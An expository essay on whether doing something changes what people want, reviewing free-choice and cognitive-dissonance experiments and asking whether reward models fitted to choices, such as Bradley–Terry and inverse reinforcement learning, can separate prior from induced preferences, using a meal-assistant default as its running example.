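# Behavior-first preference change and whether revealed-preference learning can detect it

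## Prior and induced preferences, and how a reward model reads choices

Behavior-first preference change is a change in what a person wants caused by what they have done. Economists usually assume that preferences come first and choices follow, but psychologists have long collected cases that do not fit this account. In *How actions create--not just reveal--preferences*, Ariely and Norton (2008) argue that people often form a preference on the spot, influenced by passing features of the situation, and then mistake it for a settled taste. Their next choice may be based on that mistaken memory rather than on how much they enjoy the option. Two older theories offer mechanisms for behavior-first change. According to cognitive dissonance theory, people adjust their attitudes to relieve a conflict with their actions, and according to self-perception theory, they infer their attitudes from what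 they see themselves do.

Much software now learns what people want from what they choose. If choosing can change what people want, a record of their choices partly reflects changes that the software itself caused. This makes it hard to distinguish a prior preference, which the person already had or would have developed anyway, from an induced preference, which the person would not have without the earlier behavior.

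Suppose someone orders dinner every evening through an AI assistant that offers dish A and dish B. In March, the user picks A about five times in ten. In April, the assistant makes A the default, so A arrives unless the user changes the order, and the user keeps A on 27 of 30 evenings. In May, the assistant removes the default and shows the dishes side by side, and the user picks A eight times in ten. Did the default change what the user wants?

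### From choices to scores

Economists call a preference inferred from choices a revealed preference, an idea that dates to a 1938 paper by Paul Samuelson. The simplest rule for inferring one, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it, counts X as at least as good as Y if the person ever picks X from a set that also contains Y. The rule ignores dates, so across the March and May dinners together, each dish counts as at least as good as the other because the user sometimes picked each. This implies that the user is indifferent between them. More importantly here, the encyclopedia cautions that preferences are states of mind while choices are actions, and that people also choose out of tradition, habit or moral commitment.

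A reward model gives each option a numerical score instead of only ranking the options. Such models are best known from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method for training chat assistants. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain the method for statisticians in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. People compare two answers to the same prompt. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks who the South African president is. One answer says only "Jacob Zuma", and the annotator prefers the other, which names Cyril Ramaphosa and warns that such facts change. Engineers then fit a reward model to these comparisons, often by replacing the last layer of a language model with one that outputs a single number, and train the assistant to produce answers that score well.

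The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two options:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, which matches the user's choices in March. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable. If the user chooses A eight times in ten, the best fit gives A a probability of 0.8, which corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies this formula with the binary logit model, a standard model of choice between two alternatives.

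Only the difference between the scores matters. Adding ten to both leaves every predicted probability unchanged, so, as Liu and colleagues point out, pairwise comparisons can identify only relative rewards. A model fitted to the May dinners therefore cannot distinguish a user who has come to like A from one who has stopped liking B. The formula also has no term for what the user ate last month or for whether one of the dishes was preselected. An engineer who fed in the April dinners as ordinary choices would get a difference of ln(27/3), about 2.20, from evenings when the user mostly did nothing. That difference is larger than the one the free choices in May support.

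Inverse reinforcement learning applies the same idea to sequences of actions. It infers a reward from behavior, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for behavior that earns a lot of it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) sets out the central assumption that people choose actions to maximize the reward they expect over time, given their beliefs about what those actions will lead to. The choices look partly random to an analyst because people act on things the analyst does not see. Under the usual assumption about those unseen influences, the choice probabilities take the same logit form as before.

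This approach is attractive because nobody has to write the reward down, which is hard even for a task like scrambling an egg. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, a team used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travelers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. Rawat and Rust also stress that the whole field shares a weakness, which is that many different reward functions can account for the same behavior.

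The reason to infer a reward, rather than just predict the next order, is that a preference is supposed to carry over to circumstances that the record does not contain. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax has varied too little to show what a lower one would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated what Danish buyers want from a car under the existing tax and then computed how the market would look under others. This calculation assumes that buyers' tastes stay the same when the tax changes. A meal assistant relies on the same assumption whenever it applies scores from one menu to another, and the assumption is wrong if a month of eating A can change the scores.

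### The quantity to detect

The thing to be measured is a difference between two states of the same person at the same time: what the user wants in May, and what the user would want in May had April gone differently. On the Bradley–Terry scale,

induced shift = (r_A − r_B after the April that happened) − (r_A − r_B after the April that did not)

When tastes drift by themselves, the prior preference to subtract is the one the user would have now without the default, which may differ from the one the user had in March. Suppose A is a cold noodle salad and the weather turned warm, so that without any default the user would have been picking A six times in ten by May, a score difference of 0.41. April then accounts for 1.39 minus 0.41, or 0.98, whereas a plain before-and-after comparison would attribute the full 1.39 to April. Nobody observes this prior preference, because the user lived through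 only the April with the default.

The definition has precedents in work on recommender systems and AI alignment. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) compares the shifts that a recommender induces with estimates of how users' preferences would have moved otherwise, and Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, measure induced change against a baseline policy for the AI system. Both compare worlds that differ in what the system does. Behavior-first change requires comparing worlds that differ in what the person does, because a system can change a person's preference without the person's behavior causing the change. For example, a user who read "default" as "recommended" might come to like A more while ordering B every night.

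A tester also has to specify which alternative April to compare against. An April with no default and an April with B as the default are both legitimate baselines, but they could give different answers, because a month of B might have produced an attachment to B.

### Four reasons a choice persists

Even if the April default caused the user to pick A more often in May, the user does not necessarily like A better.

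Liking may indeed have changed, so that the user enjoys or wants A more than before without having learned anything new about it that matters. This is preference change in the strict sense. Some evidence from shopping points toward it. Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010), in *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, studied packaged goods, where people are more likely to buy a brand they have bought before. The pattern remained after flexible controls for lasting differences in taste between shoppers. The data were consistent with loyalty, meaning a preference change caused by past purchases or consumption, but not with the other two explanations considered, search and learning about the product. However, purchase records don't measure enjoyment, so this result alone doesn't show that shoppers came to enjoy the brand more.

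Habit could leave much the same record. *Habit degradation strategies promote faster early reductions in unhealthy snacking habit strength* describes a habit as an association between a cue and a behavior, which people learn through repetition and then act on automatically, as when someone sees the biscuit jar and eats a biscuit. Laboratory studies have found that habitual behavior can continue after the reward is gone, as if someone kept eating biscuits that had gone stale. The evidence for a clean split between habitual and goal-directed action is better in rats than in humans. In the dinner case, the cue might be the opening screen at seven o'clock. If A turned bland, a user who ordered it for the taste would soon stop, but a user who ordered it out of habit might not.

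The user may also have learned something in April, for instance that A arrives hot and keeps well for the next day's lunch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who prefers fluoride toothpaste because she believes that fluoride prevents cavities. If she stops believing this, she may lose the preference, though she still wants healthy teeth. To separate changes in belief from changes in preference, Kanwal and Tran give each its own variable in their formal model, though they allow that each may influence the other. The distinction is hard to make for food. It is useful to ask whether the user would have picked A in March if fully informed about it, but nobody can be fully informed about a flavor they have not tasted, and someone who orders A after tasting it for the first time has arguably both learned a fact and acquired a liking.

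Or switching may be a nuisance, because the app has saved the user's spice level and side order for A, and the user would have to enter both again for B. *Dynamic Consumer Demand at Large Scale* (2026) cites studies of health insurance and electricity in which customers stayed with their provider although they would have gained a good deal by leaving. In grocery shopping, switching costs are probably smaller, more psychological and harder to observe. They are also hard to distinguish from habit in a model. *Dynamic demand for differentiated products with fixed-effects unobserved heterogeneity* (2022) shows that a common model of habit formation is equivalent to a model of switching costs as long as the cost of moving to a product does not depend on which product one leaves. This condition always holds when the menu has only A and B, because switching to one dish always means leaving the other.

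### Behavior and preference as causes of each other

Some sources use the word "preference" to cover more than liking. The encyclopedia treats changes that come from new beliefs as one kind of preference change. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) go further and count as a preference any mental process, conscious or automatic, that brings about a sense of liking or disliking. They include habits among the automatic processes.

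Franklin and colleagues start with recommender systems, which infer users' preferences from their past behavior and tailor what they show to those preferences. This tailoring changes what users do next. Behavior and preferences cause each other, and behavior often comes first and produces a new preference, so a system that changes behavior also changes preferences as a side effect. They use this argument against a common defense of nudges, the small changes in how options appear that steer people without forbidding anything. The defense is that a nudge influences behavior and leaves people's options open. But if acting on a nudge changes what people want, the nudge affects more than their behavior.

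The scope of the argument depends on how "preference" is defined. If habits count as preferences, an assistant that builds a habit of ordering A has thereby changed a preference. Under a stricter definition, we need evidence that the change in behavior led to a change in preference. The paper offers a framework supported by earlier psychological work, including that of Ariely and Norton, but no new measurement of how often this happens or how large the change is. I think we can still safely draw the weaker conclusion that nobody can assume a system built to change behavior leaves preferences alone.

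Researchers on media use have studied this kind of loop for two decades as "reinforcing spirals", a model developed by the communication scholar Michael Slater. *How to Capture Reciprocal Communication Dynamics* (Thomas, Shehata and colleagues, 2021) describes its two halves. What people watch or read influences their later attitudes (the media effect), and those attitudes influence what they watch or read next (the selection effect). For limited periods, often after some event, media use and attitudes can drive each other upward. They can also hold each other steady at a high or low level, or influence each other so weakly that a person quickly returns to a baseline. The steady case is hard to detect in choice records. A user who orders A every night cannot order it more often, so the record is flat even though each dinner may help sustain the preference behind the next one.

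Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue in the position paper *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that repeated selection may reflect a preference the person already had, the influence of earlier exposure, or both, so it is not necessarily evidence of a fixed, independent preference. They extend the point to conversational AI, where the assistant's previous replies may influence the user's next prompt.

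Even where a loop is possible, it may be weak, and differences between people can look like one. Thomas and colleagues cite a study in which adolescents who did more media multitasking also had more attention problems, but neither affected the other over time within the same adolescent. On YouTube, past preferences shape what people watch, and watching may shape later preferences, but the experiments in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* found only limited effects on polarization. Political opinions may be especially hard to change, however. In the research that Kanwal and Tran review, choosing changes preferences most often when the initial preference is weak or uncertain, like that of someone who picked A five times in ten.

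## Measuring whether a single choice changes what people like

The simplest test of behavior-first change is to have a person choose between two things they like about equally. If choosing an item makes people like it more, its rating should rise afterward and the rating of the other item should fall. Psychologists have run versions of this experiment since the 1950s, but for most of that time they overestimated the effect, because the choice is also evidence of what people already liked.

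### Brehm's free-choice experiment

Jack Brehm's *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* (1956) describes an experiment on 225 women studying psychology at the University of Minnesota. Each woman rated eight objects, including a toaster, a desk lamp, a stopwatch and a portable radio, on a scale from 1 to 8. Brehm told her that she would receive one of them as payment and let her choose between two. He boxed the one she chose and put it with her belongings. She then rated all eight again with the objects out of sight.

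Psychologists call this design the free-choice paradigm. Its usual measure is the spreading of alternatives, which is the rise in the chosen item's rating minus the rise in the rejected item's rating. Some of Brehm's students chose between articles they had rated about one point apart. The chosen article's rating then rose by 0.26 points and the rejected one's fell by 0.66, so the spreading was 0.26 − (−0.66) = 0.92. When the first ratings were about two and a half points apart, the spreading was 0.62. Both figures are corrected for the tendency of high and low ratings to move back toward the middle.

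Brehm was testing cognitive dissonance theory, which predicts more re-evaluation after a choice between options the person likes about equally. The difference between 0.92 and 0.62 was not statistically significant, but among students who had also read product reports the gap was wider (0.79 against 0.11) and significant. Another group received a product as a gift, without choosing, and rated it no higher afterward, so owning a product did not seem to be enough to make someone like it more.

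Dozens of later studies found spreading too, usually with pairs that the participant had rated equal or nearly equal.

### How a stable preference produces spreading

Chen and Risen objected in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that this procedure can produce spreading in people whose preferences never change. Ratings are imprecise. A person who rates the same poster twice will often give two different numbers, so two posters with the same rating are rarely liked exactly equally. When the person then picks one of them, the choice depends at least partly on liking, so the first rating was probably too low for the chosen poster and too high for the rejected one. On the second rating, both tend to move back toward their true values, which widens the gap between them.

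A small example shows how large this can get. Suppose a person's true liking stays at 6.6 for A and 7.4 for B on a ten-point scale, but errors in the first ratings happen to put both at 7. The person picks B 80 percent of the time. Errors in the second ratings average zero, so their expected values are 6.6 for A and 7.4 for B.

If the person picks B, the chosen item rises by 0.4 and the rejected one falls by 0.4, which gives a spreading of 0.8. If the person picks A, the chosen item falls by 0.4 and the rejected one rises by 0.4, which gives −0.8. On average,

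expected spreading = 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.48

An experimenter who compared this figure with zero would report a preference change of about half a point when none had occurred. In examples like this one, the expected spreading is (2p − 1) × d, where d is the true difference in liking and p is the chance of picking the better-liked item. It is zero if the person truly likes both items equally, or if the choice is unrelated to liking, so that p is one half.

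The same problem affects experiments that use later choices in place of ratings. Chen and Risen discuss a study in which four-year-olds and monkeys chose between two items they seemed to like equally, and then between the rejected item and a third. The children chose the rejected item only 37 percent of the time, and the original researchers took anything below 50 percent as a sign that rejecting an item had lowered its appeal. But if the items are an apple, a banana and a cherry, there are six possible orders of preference, and choosing the apple over the banana leaves three: apple–banana–cherry, apple–cherry–banana and cherry–apple–banana. The cherry ranks above the banana in two of these, so children with stable tastes would pick the banana about a third of the time.

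Brehm's comparison has a further weakness, because he left out 48 students who chose the article they had rated lower. Their first ratings were the most likely to be wrong, and their second ratings would have tended to shrink the original gap. The gift group still contained people like them, because it never made a choice. Brehm reported that the excluded students' ratings also moved in favor of what they chose, but the artifact would produce the same shift.

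Chen and Risen also tried to prove mathematically that stable preferences always yield positive spreading if ratings are unbiased but imprecise and preferences partly guide choices, but their proof fails as a general claim. In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (2015), Alós-Ferrer and Shi constructed a model that meets all the assumptions and can produce zero or even negative spreading. This can happen when the first ratings differ. For example, if a person rates two items 8 and 6, truly likes them 7.5 and 6.5, and always picks the first, the expected spreading is −1.

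Alós-Ferrer and Shi agree that the design is flawed and that researchers should replace it, but they conclude that decades of consistently positive results still point to a real effect. That conclusion doesn't apply to experiments that pair items with identical first ratings, like A and B above, because they show that the theorem does hold in that case.

### Noise in each phase

The size of the artifact depends on how noisy the ratings and choices are. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) simulated the experiment with artificial participants whose true preferences stayed fixed. In each of 10,000 runs, ten participants rated 80 items, chose between items with matching ratings, and rated everything again. Spreading appeared after difficult choices between equally rated items and almost disappeared after easy ones. Dissonance theory predicts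 the same pattern, so a larger effect after hard choices is not by itself evidence for the theory.

Most of the artificial spreading came from a fall in the rejected item's rating when both items were attractive, as in Brehm's close pairs, and from a rise in the chosen item's rating when both were unattractive.

Noise has opposite effects in different phases:

- In the first rating, more noise makes the artifact larger, because items with the same rating can then differ more in true liking.
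- In the choice, more noise makes it smaller, because the choice reveals less about liking.
- In the second rating, more noise also makes it smaller, by masking the true difference. (In the worked example, errors that average to zero would leave the expected 0.48 alone and only make it harder to detect. On a real scale, large errors also pull the average down, because ratings can't go past the ends.)

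Izuma and Murayama found essentially the same artifact whether the simulated participants used a coarse or a fine scale, so using a finer one does not help.

Randomly assigning people to different versions of the experiment helps only partly. If two groups have equally noisy ratings and choices, the artifact is the same in both and cancels out when they are compared. But a manipulation such as making the choice seem more important may also make people choose more carefully, which increases the artifact in that group. Scores for individual people are even less reliable. Izuma and Murayama estimate from the data of an earlier brain-imaging study that the traditional measure accounts for only about 28 percent of the variation between people in true preference change, which makes it unsuitable for identifying which users a choice has affected.

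### Subtracting the artifact

Chen and Risen's remedy was to measure the artifact and subtract it. One group rates items, chooses, and rates again, while a control group rates twice before choosing. The control group's choices reveal as much about its preferences but come too late to have caused any change between the two ratings.

In the first of Chen and Risen's two experiments, 80 students ranked fifteen art prints twice and chose between the two they had placed seventh and ninth in the first ranking. The control group chose after the second ranking, but the print each student would later choose had already moved up an average of 1.75 ranks relative to the other. Among students who chose between the two rankings, the chosen print moved up 2.20 ranks, which was not significantly more. If Chen and Risen had analyzed the data in the traditional way, they would have reported a significant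 effect of choice.

Each of those students made twelve choices and expected to get only one of the posters they chose, so perhaps no single choice mattered enough. In the second experiment, 100 students knew they would get the poster they chose. The spreading was 1.94 ranks with the choice in between and 0.94 without, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06).

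*Choosing what we like vs liking what we choose* (Lee and Daunizeau, 2020) repeated the comparison with 123 people and pictures of 108 sweet snacks and found a clear difference (p < 0.001).

| Experiment | Spreading, choice between the ratings | Spreading, choice after both ratings | Share present without a prior choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Risen, first (ranks) | 2.20 | 1.75 | 80% |
| Chen and Risen, second (ranks) | 1.94 | 0.94 | 48% |
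| Lee and Daunizeau (rating points) | 5.03 | 2.64 | 52% |

In these three experiments, between half and four fifths of what the traditional method would have counted as preference change appeared without any choice to cause it.

Subtracting one group's result from the other's is valid only if choices are equally informative in both groups. Chen and Risen checked this and found that the two groups contradicted their own rankings about equally often. The assumption is harder to defend when the control group chooses much later than the other group.

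Another repair, which its inventors call implicit choice, avoids a direct choice between two equally rated items, *a* and *b*. The experimenter pairs *a* with something the person rated higher and *b* with something rated lower, so the person will probably reject *a* and choose *b*. If the person chose otherwise, the main analysis dropped the items. Izuma and Murayama point out that this brings back some of the artifact, since the person's choices again decide which items count. The inventors also ran an analysis that kept all the items, and it still showed a preference change.

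### Choosing blind

A cleaner solution is to use a choice that reveals nothing about existing preferences. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, asked 21 people to rate how happy they would be to spend next year's vacation at each of 80 destinations. They then told participants that two destination names would flash on the screen too briefly to see, and asked them to pick the one they preferred. The screen actually showed only strings of symbols, for two thousandths of a second. After each button press, two names appeared with a star over the one the participant had supposedly picked.

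Participants later gave higher ratings than before to the destinations they thought they had picked (p < 0.03), and their ratings of the others did not change. In two further groups, of 19 and 20 people, a computer openly made the choice, and neither set of ratings changed. The effect in the first group was weak. The average shift was around a tenth of a point on a six-point scale, and the direct contrast between picked and rejected destinations did not reach significance (p < 0.1). A joint analysis of all three groups gave stronger evidence that ratings followed the choice only when participants believed they had made it.

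It is less clear what changed. Participants believed their unconscious mind had expressed a preference for, say, Greece over Thailand. They may have come to like the idea of Greece more, or they may have treated the button press as evidence of a taste they already had. Sharot and colleagues say their results fit either explanation.

The contrast with the computer's choices matters for the meal assistant that made dish A the default in April. If the user saw the default as the app's decision, this study gives little reason to expect a shift in liking. A small shift is more plausible if the user saw keeping the default as their own decision, but the 27 dinners are compatible with either case.

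### Does the change last?

Sharot, Fleming and colleagues (2012), in *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?*, had participants rate vacation destinations again after two and a half to three years. This time participants had seen the options and chosen freely, while a control group had watched a computer choose. Those who had chosen freely still rated the destinations they had picked in difficult choices higher than they had before choosing. The average increase was 1.3 standard deviations, which would be a very large effect, but only 18 of the original 39 participants returned, nine from each group.

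The control group made its choices only at the end, about three years after its first ratings. Izuma and Murayama object that choices made so much later may be noisier, in which case they would reflect the original preferences less closely and the control would understate the artifact. They also note that the paper reports a significant difference between the free-choice group and this control for the immediate ratings but not for the delayed ones. The evidence for a change that lasts years is therefore weak.

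There is also evidence that the effect of a choice on preference fades. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, researchers secretly swapped the faces that participants in Singapore had chosen, and two weeks later they found no differences in how attractive participants rated the faces. Experience with the chosen option may matter as well. Sharot and colleagues cite a 1971 study of business school graduates and their jobs, in which trying the chosen option reduced its inflated rating, while the rejected one stayed devalued. Participants in the vacation study didn't travel anywhere as a result of their choices, whereas someone who eats dish A every night finds out what it is like.

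### The average effect after repair

Izuma and Murayama pooled the four suitable results that existed by 2013 and found an average effect of d = 0.26, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.42 (d is a difference measured in standard deviations). An earlier meta-analysis of 18 studies, most of them open to Chen and Risen's objection, had put the effect at 0.61.

Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 studies with 2,191 participants in total, all using versions of the experiment designed to exclude the artifact. They estimated d = 0.40, with an interval from 0.32 to 0.49. Using several methods, one of them Bayesian, they found no evidence that selective publication of positive results explained the effect.

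The best single estimate for experiments of this type is d = 0.40. If spreading follows a bell curve, this means that a randomly picked person who has made a choice shows more spreading than a randomly picked control about 61 times in 100. Even Chen and Risen's results, which started the doubts, are compatible with an effect of this size. The averages and standard deviations they report give about d = 0.15 for their first experiment and about 0.38 for their second. With 50 people per group, the second experiment had only about an even chance of detecting a true effect of 0.40.

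The studies in the meta-analysis averaged 51 participants, which suggests that studies of this size are still common. An 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.40 between two groups requires about 100 people per group, and detecting a difference of 0.26 with the same probability requires about 230 per group.

### A test with paid lotteries

Nearly all of this evidence consists of ratings. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, asked whether choosing something makes people more likely to choose it again when money is at stake. They preregistered the study, and the journal reviewed the design before they collected any data.

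Each participant made sixteen choices between lotteries. In one pair, lottery *a* paid £4.70 with a probability of 32 percent and £1.50 otherwise, while lottery *b* paid £3.70 with a probability of 38 percent and £1.70 otherwise. Before participants saw that pair, they chose between *a* and a third lottery, *c*, designed to be plainly worse or better than *a*. In some versions, *c* was a copy of *a* with a chance of the larger prize that was five percentage points lower or higher. Anyone who prefers more money to less would choose *a* in the first case and reject it in the second. Participants were assigned to one case or the other at random, so differences in their first choices did not reflect differences in taste, and the researchers did not have to deceive anyone. At the end, the researchers picked one of the sixteen choices at random and paid out the lottery the participant had chosen.

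The researchers recruited 840 people in the United Kingdom through an online platform, 720 for the main comparison and 120 for a baseline. They dropped two faulty records from the main comparison. As planned, they also excluded everyone who had picked a plainly worse lottery at least once, which removed another 132 people from the main comparison. This left 586, fewer than the 650 they had calculated they would need for an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.2.

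In the eight later choices between *a* and *b*, the 298 participants who had first chosen *a* picked it 6.05 times on average, compared with 6.02 times for the 288 who had first rejected it (p = 0.37, one-tailed). The baseline group, which had never seen *a* before, averaged 6.06. The result held when the researchers put the excluded participants back in, and it did not depend on how they had constructed *c*. In their simplest regression, the estimated effect was 0.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.7, so an increase of more than about four points is unlikely.

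Four of the eight pairs left little room for an increase, because participants picked *a* between 86 and 98 percent of the time whatever they had done before. In the other four pairs, the averages were 60 percent after choosing *a* and 58 percent after rejecting it. The difference was in the predicted direction but not significant.

### Why the results differ

The lottery experiment differs from the vacation experiments in several ways at once, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters. Other studies help narrow it down.

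One possible explanation is how well people know what they are choosing. A lottery with stated prizes and probabilities is completely described, while "Greece" leaves many details unspecified. In support of this explanation, Lee and Daunizeau asked participants how sure they were of each rating and found that spreading was larger for snacks they had been less sure about. The explanation also fits the research mentioned earlier, in which choosing had the most influence on weak or uncertain preferences.

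Alós-Ferrer and Granic also question whether ratings are a good stand-in for choices. A person might rate Greece higher than Thailand and still book Thailand. But the effect is not confined to ratings. Johansson et al. (2013) found that after experimenters secretly swapped people's choices, later choices shifted along with the ratings.

Whether the choices had real consequences seems a less likely explanation. The vacation choices were hypothetical, and Sharot and colleagues acknowledge that real consequences could change the result. But Brehm reported an effect in students who expected to take their article home, and Chen and Risen found more evidence of one when students knew they would get the poster than when they probably would not.

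The lottery experiment also made the first choice easy. One lottery was better in every respect, so people gave up nothing by picking it, were left with no conflict to resolve, and learned nothing about their own taste for risk. Even in the free-choice literature, easy choices produce little or no immediate change. Alós-Ferrer and Granic concede that trade-offs may be necessary for the effect, but reply that psychologists have described it as a consequence of merely choosing, and that their design tests this description. I think they are right, and that this limits what the null result covers. Merely choosing between well-described gambles has little or no effect on later choices, but the experiment did not test hard choices between things that people know only vaguely.

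Lee and Daunizeau suggest instead that people change their valuations while deciding, not afterward. In their account, comparing two snacks draws attention to features a person had not considered when rating them one at a time, and the person keeps reassessing until confident enough to choose. In support, they found more spreading when people were more confident in their choice, whereas dissonance theory would predict the most re-evaluation after doubtful choices. Lee and Holyoak (2024) also treat the phenomenon as real and call it a "coherence shift", meaning that evaluations move into line with a decision.

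If that account is correct, part of the effect that remains after subtraction comes from deliberation and would have occurred even if the person had been interrupted just before choosing. It would still be a change in preference, but behavior would not have caused it. The blind-choice study is harder to explain this way, since participants had nothing to deliberate about before they pressed the button, but its effect was also small. The distinction matters in practice for the meal assistant because users are likely to compare options every evening if they see a side-by-side menu, while a default lets them skip the comparison.

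The two bodies of evidence also use different units. If the eight pairs are treated as one, choosing *a* 6.05 times out of eight corresponds to a Bradley–Terry score difference of about 1.13, and choosing it 6.02 times corresponds to about 1.11. By this estimate, a single easy choice in the lottery experiment shifted the score difference by roughly 0.02, compared with the 0.98 that the invented dinner example attributed to a month of defaults. The meta-analytic estimate of 0.40 can't be converted to this scale because it describes ratings relative to how much they vary between people, so a tester cannot subtract it from a reward model's scores.

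## How people's attitudes follow from what they have done

The free-choice experiments tested whether picking something makes people like it more. In a second line of research, psychologists get people to do something they would not have picked, such as arguing for a policy they oppose, and then ask for their opinion. Their opinion often shifts toward the behavior. The two classic explanations for this shift differ on which kinds of behavior should change a preference.

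### Discomfort or inference

According to Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance, people find clashing thoughts unpleasant and look for relief. A student who opposes higher tuition fees but has just written an essay in favor of them has two such thoughts. The student can't undo writing the essay, so changing the attitude is often easier. The student might instead decide that the issue is trivial or that somebody else was responsible.

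Daryl Bem's self-perception theory explains how attitudes follow from behavior without appealing to discomfort. Bem argued that people often have only weak inner evidence about their own attitudes, so they infer them as an observer would, from what they did and the circumstances. An observer who sees someone order a noodle salad night after night, with nobody pushing them to, concludes that this person likes noodle salad. The person may reach that conclusion in the same way.

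*How Self-Control Shapes the Meaning of Choice* (2017) found in experiments that thinking about self-control makes people less inclined to treat a choice as a sign of preference, even in unrelated situations. Someone who orders a salad to lose weight would then learn little about their own taste from that choice.

### One dollar or twenty

*Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959) describes the best-known experiment on the subject. Male students spent an hour on deliberately dull tasks, such as filling a tray with spools, emptying it and filling it again. The experimenter then offered some of them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks had been enjoyable. A control group received no such request. Afterward an interviewer asked all of them how enjoyable the tasks had been, on a scale from −5 to +5.

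The control group gave an average rating of −0.45 and the $20 group −0.05, but the $1 group gave +1.35. So the students paid $1 to lie came closest to believing the lie. In Festinger's account, $20 was a good enough reason to lie, so those students had little conflict to relieve. The students paid $1 lacked a good enough reason and had more conflict to relieve.

Each group had only 20 students. Festinger and Carlsmith left out another 11, including some who refused the money or told the next participant the truth. People who resist like this probably have firmer opinions, so leaving them out can make students look more changeable than they were.

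Bem's theory predicts the same ratings. If someone is paid $20 to praise a task, an observer will attribute the praise to the money, but the observer will be more inclined to believe someone paid $1. Both theories therefore predict that a good outside reason for an act weakens the act's effect on the attitude.

### Blaming the discomfort on a pill

The theories differ over whether discomfort causes the change in attitude. If it does, people who blame their discomfort on something else should have no need to change their attitudes. Zanna and Cooper tested this in 1974 by giving students a placebo pill before asking them to write an essay against their own views. Students who expected the pill to make them tense changed their attitudes little, even if they had been free to refuse the essay. Those who expected it to relax them changed more than students who expected no side effects. Self-perception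 theory has no obvious explanation for this pattern, because it gives tension no role.

Fazio, Zanna and Cooper suggested in 1977 that dissonance theory and self-perception theory are each right in different cases. They found signs that discomfort affected people's attitudes when they argued for a position they considered unacceptable, but not when the position was merely different from their favorite. Then, people seemed to infer their attitude from what they had written. If this is correct, self-perception theory applies to ordering dish A rather than dish B, since most people find either dish acceptable.

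The evidence for the division is thin. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) lists the sample sizes of 104 earlier studies in which people wrote essays against their own views. The pill experiment averaged ten people per group, and the 1977 experiment averaged eight.

### The replication in 39 laboratories

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test, reported in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. Induced compliance means getting people to act against an attitude and then measuring the attitude. Later researchers mostly replaced the two payments with two levels of freedom, reminding some participants that they could refuse and simply instructing the others. The replication took its design from a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper, which had 30 students write about an alcohol ban on campus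 and found a very large effect (d = 2.40).

The 39 laboratories, in 19 countries, recruited 4,898 students. In nearly all of them the topic was a rise in tuition fees at the students' own university. Most students had given their opinion at least a week earlier, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree). In the main session they read that a university committee wanted arguments, and they had up to five minutes to write three short paragraphs. One group wrote in favor of the increase after the experimenter reminded them that whether to write the essay was completely up to them. A second group was told to write the same kind of essay. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested other topics for future committees to study. The students then gave their opinion of the increase again.

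Before the analysis, the researchers excluded students who had guessed the purpose of the study or would not be at the same university the next year. They also excluded one laboratory where too many students refused to write the essay. This left 3,822 students, and the before-and-after comparison used 2,724 of them.

| Group | Felt free to decline (1–9) | Opinion of the increase afterward (1–9) | Change since the earlier survey |
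|---|---|---|---|
| Essay in favor, free to refuse | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| Essay in favor, on instruction | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| Neutral essay, free to refuse | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 |

Students who received the reminder felt much freer, but it made no difference to their opinions. The gap between the free and the instructed writers was d = −0.03, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.04. Students who freely wrote in favor ended up more favorable than those who wrote the neutral essay, by d = 0.26 (0.18 to 0.34), or 0.31 (0.22 to 0.41) when measured as change from the earlier survey. The results did not differ significantly between laboratories.

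The neutral group also became more favorable, by 0.47 points, without arguing for the increase. A researcher who had surveyed only the free essay writers, before and after, would have credited the essay with a full point. Subtracting the neutral group's change leaves 0.53 points. The dinner example needed the same correction when tastes would have drifted without the default. The average essay writer still firmly opposed the increase, at 2.60 out of 9.

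### Why the essays had an effect

Writing the essay affected students' attitudes regardless of whether they felt they had chosen to write it. This is hard to explain with either dissonance theory or self-perception theory. Many dissonance researchers had considered free choice essential, since students who are ordered to write an essay have an excuse for what they wrote. Self-perception theory has a similar problem, because an observer who knows that a student was told to write the essay should not infer much about the student's attitude from it. Perhaps people observe themselves carelessly and overlook the instruction.

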